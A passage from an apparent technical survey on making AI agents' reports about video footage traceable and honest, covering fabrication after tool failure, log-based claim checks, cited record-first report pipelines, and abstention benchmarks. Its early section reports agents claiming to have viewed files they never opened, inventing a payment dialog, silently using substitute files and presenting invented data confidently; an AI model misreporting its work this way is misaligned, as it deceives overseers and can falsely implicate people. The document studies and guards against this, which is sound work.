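All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may recover better. The ranking is also uncertain, because the test adjusts the amount of damage based on each model's performance and a small model produced some of the reference answers. As a simple safeguard, an agent can describe the clear frames in a new call that doesn't include its earlier answers, then compare the new description with the earlier one. If they differ, the agent should base its report on the clear frames and say when the picture was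 poor.

### Agents that report looking when they did not

An agent that opens its own files can also report viewing something it never opened. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, has a category for claimed actions that don't appear in the record of the agent's steps. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button, reported a payment confirmation dialog that had never appeared, and then created calendar events from reservation details it had never received. *SCOPE* (2025) describes logs in which an agent noted that its tools could not read the files, wrote a "hypothetical" analysis instead and ended with a confident answer based on invented data.

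Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on tasks like these. In one group of tasks, the necessary information was only in an attached file, and the researchers had disabled every tool that could read it. Kimi-k2 failed to report the problem in 97.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1, the best performer, in 27.5 per cent. In another group, the requested file was unreadable but a file with a similar name was next to it. GLM-4.5 used the substitute without mentioning it 90 per cent of the time. An agent that can't open the stockroom clip might likewise describe another clip in the same folder.

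Agents seem much less likely to fabricate an answer when a tool reports its failure clearly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, using a tool that never returned a usable one. In 14.1 per cent of cases, the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining. This never happened when the tool returned an explicit error, but it happened in 45.3 per cent of cases when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

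That zero is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' results, since many of their broken tools also returned error messages. The most likely explanation is that an agent can't easily guess the balance of an invented account, but could often give a plausible answer to Guo and colleagues' tasks without the file. Questions about footage are more like those tasks, because any model can produce a plausible story about a person and a shelf. An error message is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

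Sethi and colleagues also tried a simple fix, requiring the model to begin its answer with `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` and telling it when to use each. The rate of false answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. The line seems to work because it gives the model something to write other than an answer. But every item in the test had an unusable result, so the test doesn't show how often the line would lead a model to reject good data. Guo and colleagues got only limited improvement from a change to the prompt.

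### Checks to build into the software

Ordinary code can do most of this checking, and it should start before the model writes anything. For the stockroom video, the code would confirm that the file opens, the video lasts ten minutes, and the extracted frames are neither black nor all identical. For the delivery note, it would confirm that the page image isn't blank. If a check fails, the code should return an explicit error, because an empty result marked as a success leads models to invent content.

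The agent should also confirm that it has the right file. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training eliminated invented answers to blank images, but that the remaining failures involved genuine images of the right kind that weren't the ones in question. An agent could make the same mistake with yesterday's clip from the same camera. Comparing the file's camera name, recording date and checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with those of the intended file would catch the error.

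A model can also screen the input for relevance. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found that when 14 models had no relevant visual evidence, they still answered 57 to 75 per cent of the time. Adding a separate check of whether the image matched the question cut this to 7.5 per cent. The check correctly classified images as related, unrelated or blank 83.5 per cent of the time. It would be little help if the agent received yesterday's clip instead of today's, since both match the question equally well.

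The software should log what it sends to the model. The agent shouldn't write this log, because its account of what it viewed is what needs checking. Each entry needs to include the file's checksum, the time of every frame, the resolution and any error. The stockroom log might show 128 frames from the whole clip, then 100 frames from 04:00 to 04:25.

A program can then compare each claim in the report with the log:

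- A claim about a moment needs a frame from that moment. "At 04:11 the right hand is out of view" fails if the agent loaded only the 128 frames.
- A claim about a movement needs frames from before and after it, close enough together to show the change.
- A claim that something is not visible needs frames across the whole period, and the report should give the gap between them.
- A quotation from the soundtrack needs an entry showing that the agent received the audio or a transcript.

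If a claim fails the check, the agent can load and view the missing stretch of video or delete the claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a cruder version of this check, marking a run as fabricated if the final answer includes a claimed tool result but the step logs contain no tool output. That would catch an agent that never opened the clip, but not one that opened the wrong minute.

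A log shows only that the frames reached the model, which may still have answered from its language prior. An operator can test for this by asking the same question with and without the source. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two answers as *M(x, q)* and *M(∅, q)*, where *M* is the model, *x* the image, *q* the question and *∅* the absence of an image. The second call takes little compute because it contains no visual tokens.

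Comparing a model's answers with and without the clip works better when the answer is hard to guess. A model is likely to answer "a box" to "What did the person take from the shelf?" whether or not it has the clip, so "What color is the person's jacket?" is a better question. If the model answers "red" every time with the clip, and names various colors or declines without it, the answer probably comes from the clip. Answers that match with and without the clip are harder to interpret, because a model can look at the footage and find what it expected. An operator should treat a match as a reason to check the cited frames, not as proof that the model invented the answer.

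Asadi and colleagues report that a system for reading heart images, built by a team that overlaps with theirs, used this comparison along with rephrased questions. The system's mirage rate fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy, even though the models inside it still produced mirages on their own. Nobody has shown the same result for surveillance video, where an operator would have to repeat the comparison for each important claim.

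## Recording single observations and building a cited report

Even when the model receives the right frames, its report is hard to check unless each sentence can be traced to a moment in the footage. One solution is for the agent to first record small observations, each with a time and a source, and then write the report from those records alone. A reader who doubts a sentence can look up its record and go to that second of the video. Most research on this design covers news articles written from collections of short clips, but the steps would be the same for footage from a stockroom camera.

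### Articles cut down to what the videos support

In *WIKIVIDEO*, Martin, Kriz and colleagues (2025) built a collection of articles in which every statement is supported by a video. They started with the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about events such as the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame. A language model split each sentence into single claims, and experts corrected the result. Annotators watched videos of the event and marked whether the picture, the sound or on-screen text supported each claim. Three of the researchers then rewrote each opening section to include all the supported claims and nothing else. Six of the 58 events had too few supported claims to make an article, which left 52 events and 398 videos.

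On-screen text supported about 28 of an average event's 51 claims, sound supported 25, and the picture itself supported 18, with some claims supported by more than one of these. An agent should therefore record which of them each observation relies on.

The researchers also built an automatic writer. One model described each video, another prompted it for missing details, and a text-only model turned the descriptions into an article. They withheld the event's name from the writer and told it not to use outside knowledge, but its article on the Notre-Dame fire still included details that appeared in none of the videos. The fire is so famous that a model can recognize it from a description and add details learned in training.

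*Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest designed to avoid this problem by using events from 2025, after the models' training data ended. Systems had to write cited articles answering 19 requests, such as a statistician's request for seat counts from the Canadian election. For the reference articles, annotators first wrote small claims from each video and then combined them.

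### How MARQUIS records what a video shows

*MARQUIS* (Chakraborty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry that closely followed the record-first design. The system first finds relevant videos by splitting a request into about 23 short searches, running them over nearly 110,000 videos and reordering the results. In the part of the contest that tested writing, the organizers supplied the relevant videos, so search errors had no effect.

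A vision-language model then takes notes on each video without being given a question. It receives one frame per second, up to 128 frames. The prompt calls for one fact per note and forbids inference, speculation, causal explanation and combining information from several videos. One note from an election clip reads "A woman with short blonde hair and a beige jacket is speaking." It is tagged "visual" and covers the first six seconds. It doesn't include a guess at her name or job. If a video contains nothing usable, the model can return an empty list.

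Notes taken this way can't be biased by a leading question, but many of them will be irrelevant. The system therefore makes another pass, in which the model is given the request and extracts only claims that bear on it. Each claim comes with a time, a source type and a short description of the evidence. For example, one claim is "More than 50 people have been rescued in Western Alaska", and its description gives the source as on-screen text. But the claim is worded as a plain fact, so a writer that copies it without the description will present the rescue as established when the only evidence is a caption. It would be safer to record "On-screen text says that more than 50 people have been rescued in Western Alaska."

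### Records for the stockroom

For the stockroom clip and its delivery note, the records might look like this:

| Record | Time or place | Modality | Observation | What was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 04:05 | Visual | A box is on the shelf. | The far side of the shelf |
| R2 | 04:10–04:13 | Visual | A person in a red jacket stands at the shelf, back to the camera. | The person's right hand and the front of their body |
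| R3 | 04:10–04:20 | Visual | The person is between the camera and the shelf. | The shelf |
| R4 | 04:13 | Visual | The person's right hand comes back into view. | The shelf |
| R5 | 04:20 | Visual | The shelf is in view and no box is visible on it. | The far side of the shelf |
| R6 | Delivery note, quantity | Text | The quantity reads "1?0". | The middle digit, under a smudge |

The last column is an addition to MARQUIS's format. Without it, a writer that hasn't seen the clip would know about a box, a person and an empty shelf, but might not know that the camera lost sight of the shelf in between. R5 also records that something is absent, which a prompt asking only for visible facts might not produce.

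### Scoring the records separately

MARQUIS uses CLUE, a separate model from the one that records the observations, to compare each record with its source video. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) introduces CLUE, which returns a support score from 0 to 1 estimating how likely it is that the source supports the claim. CLUE is right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time on claims about video. MARQUIS drops records that score below 0.5 and passes on the rest with their wording unchanged.

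That cut-off is more lenient than it sounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a general-purpose Qwen model as the scorer, with written instructions. Under those instructions, a claim scores 60 to 80 per cent if the video strongly suggests it but critical details are missing or obscured. "The person took the box" fits that description. It would pass the cut-off, and the writer would receive it in the same form as "A box is on the shelf."

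Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would exclude that claim, but it could also exclude correct observations from blurry footage. A better solution is to give each record a separate label: observation if viewers could confirm it from the clip alone, inference if they couldn't. The support score then needs to measure only how strong the evidence is.

The scorer also receives less of the video than the recorder. It gets one frame every two seconds, at 256 by 256 pixels. In the stockroom example, it would have only one or two of these frames from the three seconds when the person's hand is hidden.

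### A writer that never sees the video

The model that writes the article receives only the records. If no record supports a statement in the article, the writing model must have added it, and anyone can find the addition by comparing the article with the records. However, the writing model can't detect mistakes in the records or return to the source for something the recorder missed.

MARQUIS has several ways of producing the final text. The simplest prints the records as a numbered list with citations, without using a model. Another, adapted from a text system called GINGER, groups the records by subject and ranks the groups. It then compresses each of the top five groups into one sentence of at most 40 words and joins the sentences into an article.

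Other versions break the request into 10 to 25 questions, answer each one using the relevant videos and merge the answers. The iterative version also runs up to five rounds of follow-up questions.

The last version, MARQUIS-RLM, is an agent that can go back to the videos between steps, which helps when records conflict. While working on the Canadian election, it found one video showing the Liberals with 152 seats and another showing 119 or 120. It first treated 152 as more authoritative, but then requested the transcript and found that 152 was the number of seats the party held before the election. The prompt for the question-answering versions instead tells the model to make a "best guess" and suggests that the largest seat count is probably the most recent. With these two videos, that rule would have picked the number from before the vote.

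### What annotators and automatic scores preferred

Three annotators rated the contest articles from 1 to 5 for factuality, adequacy, coherence, relevance and fluency. An automatic method called MiRAGE scored the articles' claims and citations. Information precision is the share of an article's claims that the reference supports, and information recall is the share of the reference's claims that the article covers. Citation precision is the share of claims that the cited videos support. Citation recall measures how much of the reference the article both covers and attributes to the right videos.

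| MARQUIS version | Human score | Information precision | Information recall | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 2.67 | 71.1% | 39.4% | 60.4% | 23.7% |
| Single prompt (baseline) | 3.09 | 76.4% | 41.0% | 61.7% | 22.8% |
| GINGER | 3.12 | 77.6% | 40.4% | 64.3% | 22.6% |
| Agent (RLM) | 3.30 | 70.8% | 38.5% | 59.2% | 27.2% |
| Single-round questions | 3.07 | 33.1% | 30.6% | 27.7% | 28.1% |
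| Single-round questions with GINGER | 3.42 | 54.4% | 32.4% | 32.6% | 23.8% |
| Iterative questions | 3.83 | 34.7% | 31.3% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| Iterative questions with GINGER | 3.69 | 34.5% | 29.0% | 25.7% | 22.6% |

The plain list had the lowest human score of these versions, and no annotator chose it as the best answer to any request. It also gained little on the automatic measures, with citation recall only about one percentage point higher than GINGER's. Statements in a list of single observations should be the fastest to check against the video, but nobody measured how long checking took.

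Iterative question answering had the highest human score in the contest, but its information precision was only 34.7 per cent. The precision was low partly because it returned empty or nearly empty articles for some requests. It scored zero on every automatic measure for seven of the 19. On the other 12, its information precision averaged 55 per cent and GINGER's averaged 75 per cent. The seven failures therefore account for a little over half of the gap between the two versions. A claim missing from the reference may still be true, so the remaining 20-point gap doesn't show that a fifth of the claims were invented.

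Missing evidence didn't explain every failure. On one request about youth protests in Nepal, the iterative version scored zero, while GINGER's information precision was 93 per cent.

Martin, Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators rated systems higher for admitting gaps, while MiRAGE scored them lower for it. That is plausible, but the question-answering versions also used the soundtrack, which the list and GINGER versions did not, and they used a larger model to examine the videos. The results therefore don't show that people prefer question answering to a report built from records. Factuality was only one of the five qualities annotators rated, so a well-written article could score highly despite unsupported details.

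### When the filter is also the judge

MARQUIS used CLUE to filter its records, and the contest used CLUE within MiRAGE to judge the finished articles. If CLUE wrongly accepts a claim as a filter, it is likely to accept it again as a judge. If it wrongly rejects a correct claim, that claim never reaches the article, where it would have lowered the score. GINGER's citation precision of 64.3 per cent therefore partly measures how consistent CLUE's judgements are. The results don't include an unfiltered version, so the size of this effect is unknown.

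The overlap extends beyond the filter, because Qwen models wrote MARQUIS's records and articles, and CLUE is built on a Qwen model and trained on labels from other Qwen models. Some of the same researchers also worked on CLUE, MARQUIS and the contest. The human scores don't depend on CLUE, so they are a useful check despite their other limits.

Studies of text systems show how large this kind of inflation can be. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a search system that used a language-model evaluator internally and scored 0.81 when a model graded its results, but 0.63 when people did. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tuned a report-writing system to score well with its judge. The system got near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation leaked or were predictable.

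There is less evidence that a judge favors articles because the same model wrote them. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compared different judges on the same answers. When the answers had avoided a planted false claim, a judge that shared the writer's model flagged them 4.3 percentage points less often than other judges did. The paper doesn't present this as leniency, because the judges were also looking for other kinds of error. Still, using a judge from a different model family, as *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) does for text reports, is a simple precaution.

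### Finding the evidence first

*TRACE* (Yan, Gorugantu and colleagues, 2026) locates the evidence before any model writes a claim. The system reads the on-screen text in each video, detects objects and arranges the results in a timeline. A text-only model searches the timeline for moments relevant to the request. A vision-language model then receives 100 evenly spaced frames and up to 30 more from those moments, along with the timeline entries and a transcript. It is instructed to treat the entries as hints and check them against the video.

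On eight topics, using the timeline raised the vision-language model's citation recall from 44.0 to 62.8 per cent but lowered its citation precision from 99.0 to 93.9 per cent. In the contest, TRACE's human score of 3.825 was almost identical to the iterative question-answering version's 3.833, while its information precision (64.0 per cent) and citation recall (40.5 per cent) were much higher than that version's. This is the best evidence from the contest that an article can be both good and traceable.

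TRACE would probably do less well on the stockroom clip, which has none of the captions and scoreboards that fill news footage. Its object detector recognizes 80 everyday categories, which include people but not cardboard boxes, so the timeline would show when the person was at the shelf but not that the box was missing afterwards. Yan and colleagues include the evenly spaced frames partly to guard against gaps like this.

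### Sending the system back to the video

*CRAFT* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) checks claims after a vision-language model has extracted them and returns the doubtful ones for another attempt. One program compares each claim with the part of the video it cites, while another looks for pairs of claims that may contradict each other. A small language model decides whether each contradiction is real and suggests a repair. The vision-language model then reviews the video again with this feedback and revises its claims. The loop runs for up to four rounds and stops early if the claims no longer change.

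In the stockroom video, a critic might reject "The person put the box under their jacket" because no frame shows it. The model could replace that claim with "The person's right hand is out of view." But it might instead reword the claim until the critic accepts it, so the software should save every version.

The critic loop improved CRAFT's scores less than a simpler change, requiring each claim to contain a single fact. Adding the critic raised the average of the six automatic scores from 0.518 to 0.535. Adding the single-fact requirement raised it to 0.673, and adding transcripts raised it to 0.739. The single-fact requirement raised information precision from 49.1 to 80.8 per cent. The researchers added these features in a fixed order, so the critic might have contributed more if they had added it last. Even so, the results suggest that an operator with limited time should start by splitting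 up the claims.

CRAFT did much worse in the contest than in its developers' own tests. Its citation precision fell from 93.5 per cent with a Qwen judge to 50.9 per cent on the official leaderboard, which used CLUE. The change of judge may not be the main reason, because the two tests may have covered different requests. TRACE's citation precision also fell, from 93.9 per cent on its eight topics to 49.8 per cent. CRAFT's best human score was 2.54, and none of its articles received a vote for best answer.

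### How inferences return in the prose

Accurate records can still produce a misleading article. "After a person in a red jacket stood at the shelf, the box was gone" follows from R1, R2 and R5, but most readers will conclude that the person took the box. A misplaced "so" or "then" would turn that conclusion into an explicit claim. A list avoids this problem by leaving the records unconnected, but that also makes it tiresome to read.

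A pipeline like GINGER's could introduce the inference at several points. The model that groups the records might label R1, R2 and R5 "removal of the box", although none of them describes a removal. The 40-word limit makes the next step more likely to drop the hidden hand and the blocked view. The final step asks for smoother transitions, and a causal link is the smoothest way to connect a person to a missing box. The prompts forbid new information, and CRAFT's writer is explicitly told not to add causal links, but the Notre-Dame article shows that a model can ignore such instructions.

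Merging similar claims can also produce wrong citations. When several videos support the same fact, TRACE keeps the most complete version of the claim and attaches all the citations to it. Suppose one camera shows a person at a shelf and another shows the same person holding a box. If the system merged those claims, it would cite both cameras for the box, though only the second shows it. To reduce this risk, TRACE has a model confirm that the claims state the same thing before merging them.

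Avoiding these risks doesn't require leaving out all inferences. Even the contest's reference articles include conclusions that annotators drew by combining small claims.

MARQUIS-RLM comes close to a solution. It stores its conclusions in a list called "findings", apart from the timed facts, and passes only selected facts to the writer. This helps keep the conclusions out of the article, but it also means that the reader never receives them. A report could instead print them in a separate, labelled section, as the stockroom standard requires, and cite the records behind each one:

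> At 04:05 a box is on the shelf (R1). From 04:10 to 04:13 a person in a red jacket stands at the shelf with their back to the camera and their right hand out of view (R2). The person blocks the view of the shelf until 04:20 (R3), when no box is visible on it (R5). The person may have removed the box (inferred from R1, R2, R3 and R5). The box could also have fallen behind the shelf, or someone could have taken it from the far side, which is out of view.

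Software can check that every sentence in the observations section cites a record and that every inference lists the records it depends on. If someone later finds that record R5 is wrong because the box was still on the shelf in deep shadow, the software can flag any inference that depends on it for review. Software can't reliably tell whether a sentence goes beyond its records, so a separate model or a person has to compare the two.

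None of these teams tested a report with a separate inference section, so readers' responses to one haven't been measured. The plain list's low score is a reason to put readable prose first and attach the full records for anyone who needs to check the prose.

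## Saying when a video does not show enough to answer

Even when a report has a separate place for inferences, the agent still has to recognize which questions the footage leaves open. The person's right hand either touched the box or didn't, but the stockroom clip doesn't show which. The agent should abstain here, which means saying that the evidence does not settle the question. Abstaining when the evidence does settle the question, for example by saying that the color of the jacket is impossible to determine, is called false abstention. A good test has to count this error too.

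### Pairs with one difference

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, built such a test at Meta from simulated physics scenes. It contains 1,404 pairs. Each pair has a control version, which a viewer can answer, and a void version, which nobody can answer because the researchers changed one thing:

- In 202 pairs, a wall or other obstacle blocks the view of the outcome.
- In 500 pairs, the void clip stops before the outcome, such as a ball landing to the left or right of a seesaw. The researchers chose scenes in which tiny differences change the result, so the visible frames don't allow a prediction.
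- In the other 702 pairs, the clip stays the same but the question is ill-posed, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

The correct answers for the control versions come from the simulator's record of what happened in each scene. When the researchers reviewed the blocked-view pairs by hand, they still had to correct 22 and discard 24, mostly because of duplicated clips or questions that didn't match the picture.

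Sixteen models responded in free text. A panel of three models, including a version of Qwen3-VL that was also among the sixteen, read the responses without seeing the videos and decided by majority vote whether each was an abstention. A response that expressed doubt but still gave an answer, such as "I'm not sure, but it goes left", counted as an answer.

### Scoring answers and abstentions together

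Pramono and colleagues combine the results in the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, or PECS:

*PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention − false abstention)*

Accuracy is the share of control versions the model answers correctly. Correct abstention is the share of void versions on which it abstains, and false abstention is the share of control versions on which it abstains.

With a plain prompt that didn't mention abstaining, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72 per cent of the control versions correctly. It abstained on 30 per cent of the void versions and 1.5 per cent of the control versions:

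*0.72 × (0.30 − 0.015) ≈ 0.21*

The researchers then added one sentence telling the model not to guess and to respond "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Accuracy stayed at 72 per cent, correct abstention rose to 83 per cent and false abstention to 4.2 per cent:

*0.72 × (0.83 − 0.042) ≈ 0.57*

The published scores, 0.199 and 0.564, differ slightly from the products of the averages because the researchers calculate PECS for each of four parts of the test and then average the results. With the plain prompt, the four scores were 0.127, 0.230, 0.114 and 0.325.

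A model that always abstains scores zero, because its accuracy is zero and its two abstention rates cancel out. A model that never abstains also scores zero, even if it answers every control version correctly, because both abstention rates are zero.

With the plain prompt, the best score was only 0.292, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the worst was 0.018. Adding a sentence that permitted abstaining raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by more than the gap between those two. Permission to abstain is therefore the easiest improvement for an operator to make, but it led Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to abstain on 26 per cent of the questions it could have answered, up from 3 per cent.

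The sentence also had little effect on some kinds of question. In an earlier version of the test, adding it raised the abstention rate only from zero to 4 per cent when models were asked whether a block would slide off a surface. When they were asked which of two balls would leave a tunnel first, the rate rose from 41 to 81 per cent. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the instruction works less well on yes-or-no questions with a strong expected answer. "Did the person take the box?" is that sort of question, which is another reason to ask what happens at the shelf instead.

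### Invented details behind wrong answers

In one void clip, the object's movement was completely out of view. When asked whether the object reached the wall, Gemini 2.5 Pro still responded that it entered from the right at 1.0 seconds, hit the left wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back.

Pramono and colleagues sampled about 100 confident answers to unanswerable questions from each of six models and had another model classify the errors. Between 87 and 99 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, contained at least one invented visual detail. On a smaller sample, the classifier's labels for this category matched those of two human annotators 97 per cent of the time.

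Asking an agent to give its evidence is a weak safeguard when nobody checks the evidence. An agent that wrongly reports a theft from stockroom footage may also report that "the hand closes around the box at 04:11" when the footage at that time shows only the person's back. The exact time makes the claim look better supported.

### Bad questions are easier to spot than missing evidence

Models abstained much more often on ill-posed questions than on videos that stopped too early. With the plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 55 per cent of the ill-posed questions about the seesaws, dice and similar scenes, but on only 6.5 per cent of the clips that ended before the outcome. Across the sixteen models, the first rate was typically about four times the second. The gap was smaller for blocked views, where the ill-posed questions asked about details that weren't observable, so models couldn't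 reject them from their wording alone.

A model can reject a question about "the weight of the red color" without looking at the video, because colors have no weight. An operator who tests an agent with such trick questions may therefore overestimate how well it will handle a question about a hand that is hidden from view.

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the part of the test. Cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget made almost no difference to its score. The reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL model abstained on 72 per cent of the ill-posed questions about seesaws and dice, compared with 82 per cent for the ordinary version. In about a quarter of the reasoning version's sampled failures, its reasoning contained doubts about the evidence that were missing from its final answer. An operator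 who can read the reasoning could check it for doubts that the report omits.

### Signs of missing evidence inside the model

A model might fail to abstain because its processing doesn't distinguish answerable clips from unanswerable ones, or because it does but the distinction doesn't show in its answer. Pramono and colleagues looked for the distinction in Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the input as it passes through the network's layers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell void from control versions using those states. To keep the probe from just learning to detect a wall, they trained it on one part of the test and tried it on another.

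They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random void version above a random control version. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 and were about as high when the researchers used only void versions that the model had confidently answered. They picked the best layer for each result afterwards, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

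They then tested whether this internal difference affects what the model writes. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for void and control versions and added it at one layer while the model answered, a technique called steering. When the prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know", abstention on answerable clips rose from 11 to 54 per cent. With the plain prompt, it rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. Subtracting the difference made the model answer more of the unanswerable questions.

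These results suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B detects missing evidence and that the plain prompt keeps it from reporting this. The explanation fits the other two models less well, because with the plain prompt, steering raised abstention on answerable clips from 3 to 17 per cent in Gemma 4 E4B and from 13 to 50 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. The added numbers might also partly represent a general tendency to hedge. Steering isn't a remedy, since it made the models abstain on questions they should have answered. All three are small open models, and all the scenes were simulated.

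Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, found a similar signal with mostly real footage. They trained probes on seven unmodified video models to detect whether the video had already shown the part needed for an answer. AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, and was still 0.72 when they used only questions the model got wrong. When they kept the frames the same and changed only the question, the probe's reading reversed in 66 per cent of pairs, so the signal depends on the question as well as the frames.

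An AUROC of 0.73 is too low to settle any single case, and operators who use a model through a company's API usually can't read its hidden states anyway. The lesson for them is that a model that fails to abstain doesn't always need better vision.

### Newer models and real footage

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, tested more recent models on 598 real clips of household and everyday tasks. Annotators sorted 1,721 questions into three groups: answerable if the video shows the answer, guessable if the answer isn't visible but something in the picture narrows it down, and unanswerable if nothing visible helps answer it. For example, when a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring, the question of what work comes next is guessable.

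The researchers asked each question with a plain prompt and with a three-way prompt that allowed a direct answer, a hedged guess or a refusal. The table gives the share of questions in each group that received the right kind of response.

| Model and prompt | Answerable: correct answer | Guessable: correct answer, marked as a guess | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, plain | 97.7% | 3.3% | 47.9% |
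| GPT-6.1 Terra, three-way | 92.4% | 49.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | 96.7% | 2.1% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, three-way | 95.7% | 24.3% | 86.2% |

Both models still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions when they did not have permission to abstain. With permission they did much better, and abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of the answerable questions.

On the guessable questions, GPT-6.1 Terra with the plain prompt gave an answer that fitted the clues 85.5 per cent of the time, but it almost always stated that answer as fact rather than as an inference. Gemini 3.8 Flash with the three-way prompt abstained on 35 per cent of these questions, so it withheld inferences that the clues could have supported.

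PECS can't measure this difference because it has no category for a marked guess. Applied to the three-way results, its formula would give Gemini about 0.82 and GPT about 0.72, although GPT was twice as likely as Gemini to label a correct guess as a guess. A test for agents that write reports should score guesses separately.

How often a model abstains also depends on why the answer is missing. With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra abstained on 73 per cent of questions about blank clips, but on only 40 per cent of a sample of questions about ordinary footage that didn't contain the answer. Tests with blank or missing input are useful for finding failed uploads, but they overstate how well a model recognizes that ordinary footage doesn't contain the answer. With the three-way prompt, both of these models had the most trouble with details that were in view but too small or blurred. Most of the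 open models had the most trouble with events before or after the clip.

Every model abstained less often on "why" questions. When a question referred to an event that the video didn't show, GPT-6.1 Terra accepted the false assumption 46 per cent of the time, even with the three-way prompt, compared with 13 per cent for Gemini.

A prompt for the stockroom agent could offer the same three responses:

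> If the clip shows the answer, give it with the time. If the clip only shows something that narrows the answer down, write "Probably", the answer and the visible clue. If nothing visible bears on the question, say that the clip does not show the answer and explain why. If the question assumes something the clip does not show, say so first.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Even if models can abstain when told to, they seldom do so unprompted. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this on how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess, as a student does in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.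 Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t/(1 − t)* points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, an answer is worth on average

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent sure gains by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. One that is 70 per cent sure loses, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

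Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base a general test's penalties on real harm, because the harm depends on how the system is used. An operator with a single use can try to do so. If a false statement about an employee is 19 times as bad as a correct one is useful, the confidence threshold for answering should be 95 per cent. For sorting footage that a person will watch anyway, 50 per cent may be enough.

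The argument about incentives is mathematically simple and hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of the problem it explains, because the paper doesn't compare models trained under the two kinds of grading, and the ten tests don't measure video understanding. The remedy works only if a model's confidence reflects its chance of being right.

### Answering only above a set confidence

In selective answering, the system accepts a model's answer if its confidence score meets a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model rated its own confidence from 0 to 1. The last column below, calculated from his counts, gives the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with them at 95 per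 cent confidence.

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Measured error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% | 28% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 14% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 9% |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to promise a particular error rate. The measured rate of 9.4 per cent rests on 18 errors in 191 answers, so the true rate could be 14 per cent, which would exceed a limit of 10 per cent. To stay below that limit with reasonable certainty, this system could answer only about one question in six. Labeling more test questions would reduce the uncertainty and might allow a lower threshold.

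*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that ordinary thresholds don't generally guarantee an error rate among accepted answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to get one:

1. Collect questions with known answers from the same kind of material that the system will handle.
2. For each possible threshold, measure the error rate among the accepted answers and calculate its upper limit.
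3. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the upper limit below the target.

Trying many thresholds on the same questions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so choosing a few in advance is safer. *Sample then Identify* (2024) applies a related method to models that take images as well as text, but it controls how often a set of possible answers contains no correct one. In its tests, that rate never exceeded the user's chosen limit.

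Any such guarantee is an average over many questions, and it holds only while new questions resemble the labeled ones. When Ortiz cut the number of frames from as many as 18 to six, the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, and he concludes that confidence doesn't track how much the model has seen. His figures are less worrying than that conclusion, because the error rate without a threshold rose only from 23.6 to 27.4 per cent, so most questions didn't need the missing frames. At the 0.71 threshold, the system answered fewer questions and its error rate stayed at about 9 per cent. These results may not hold for a question that depends on three seconds of footage.

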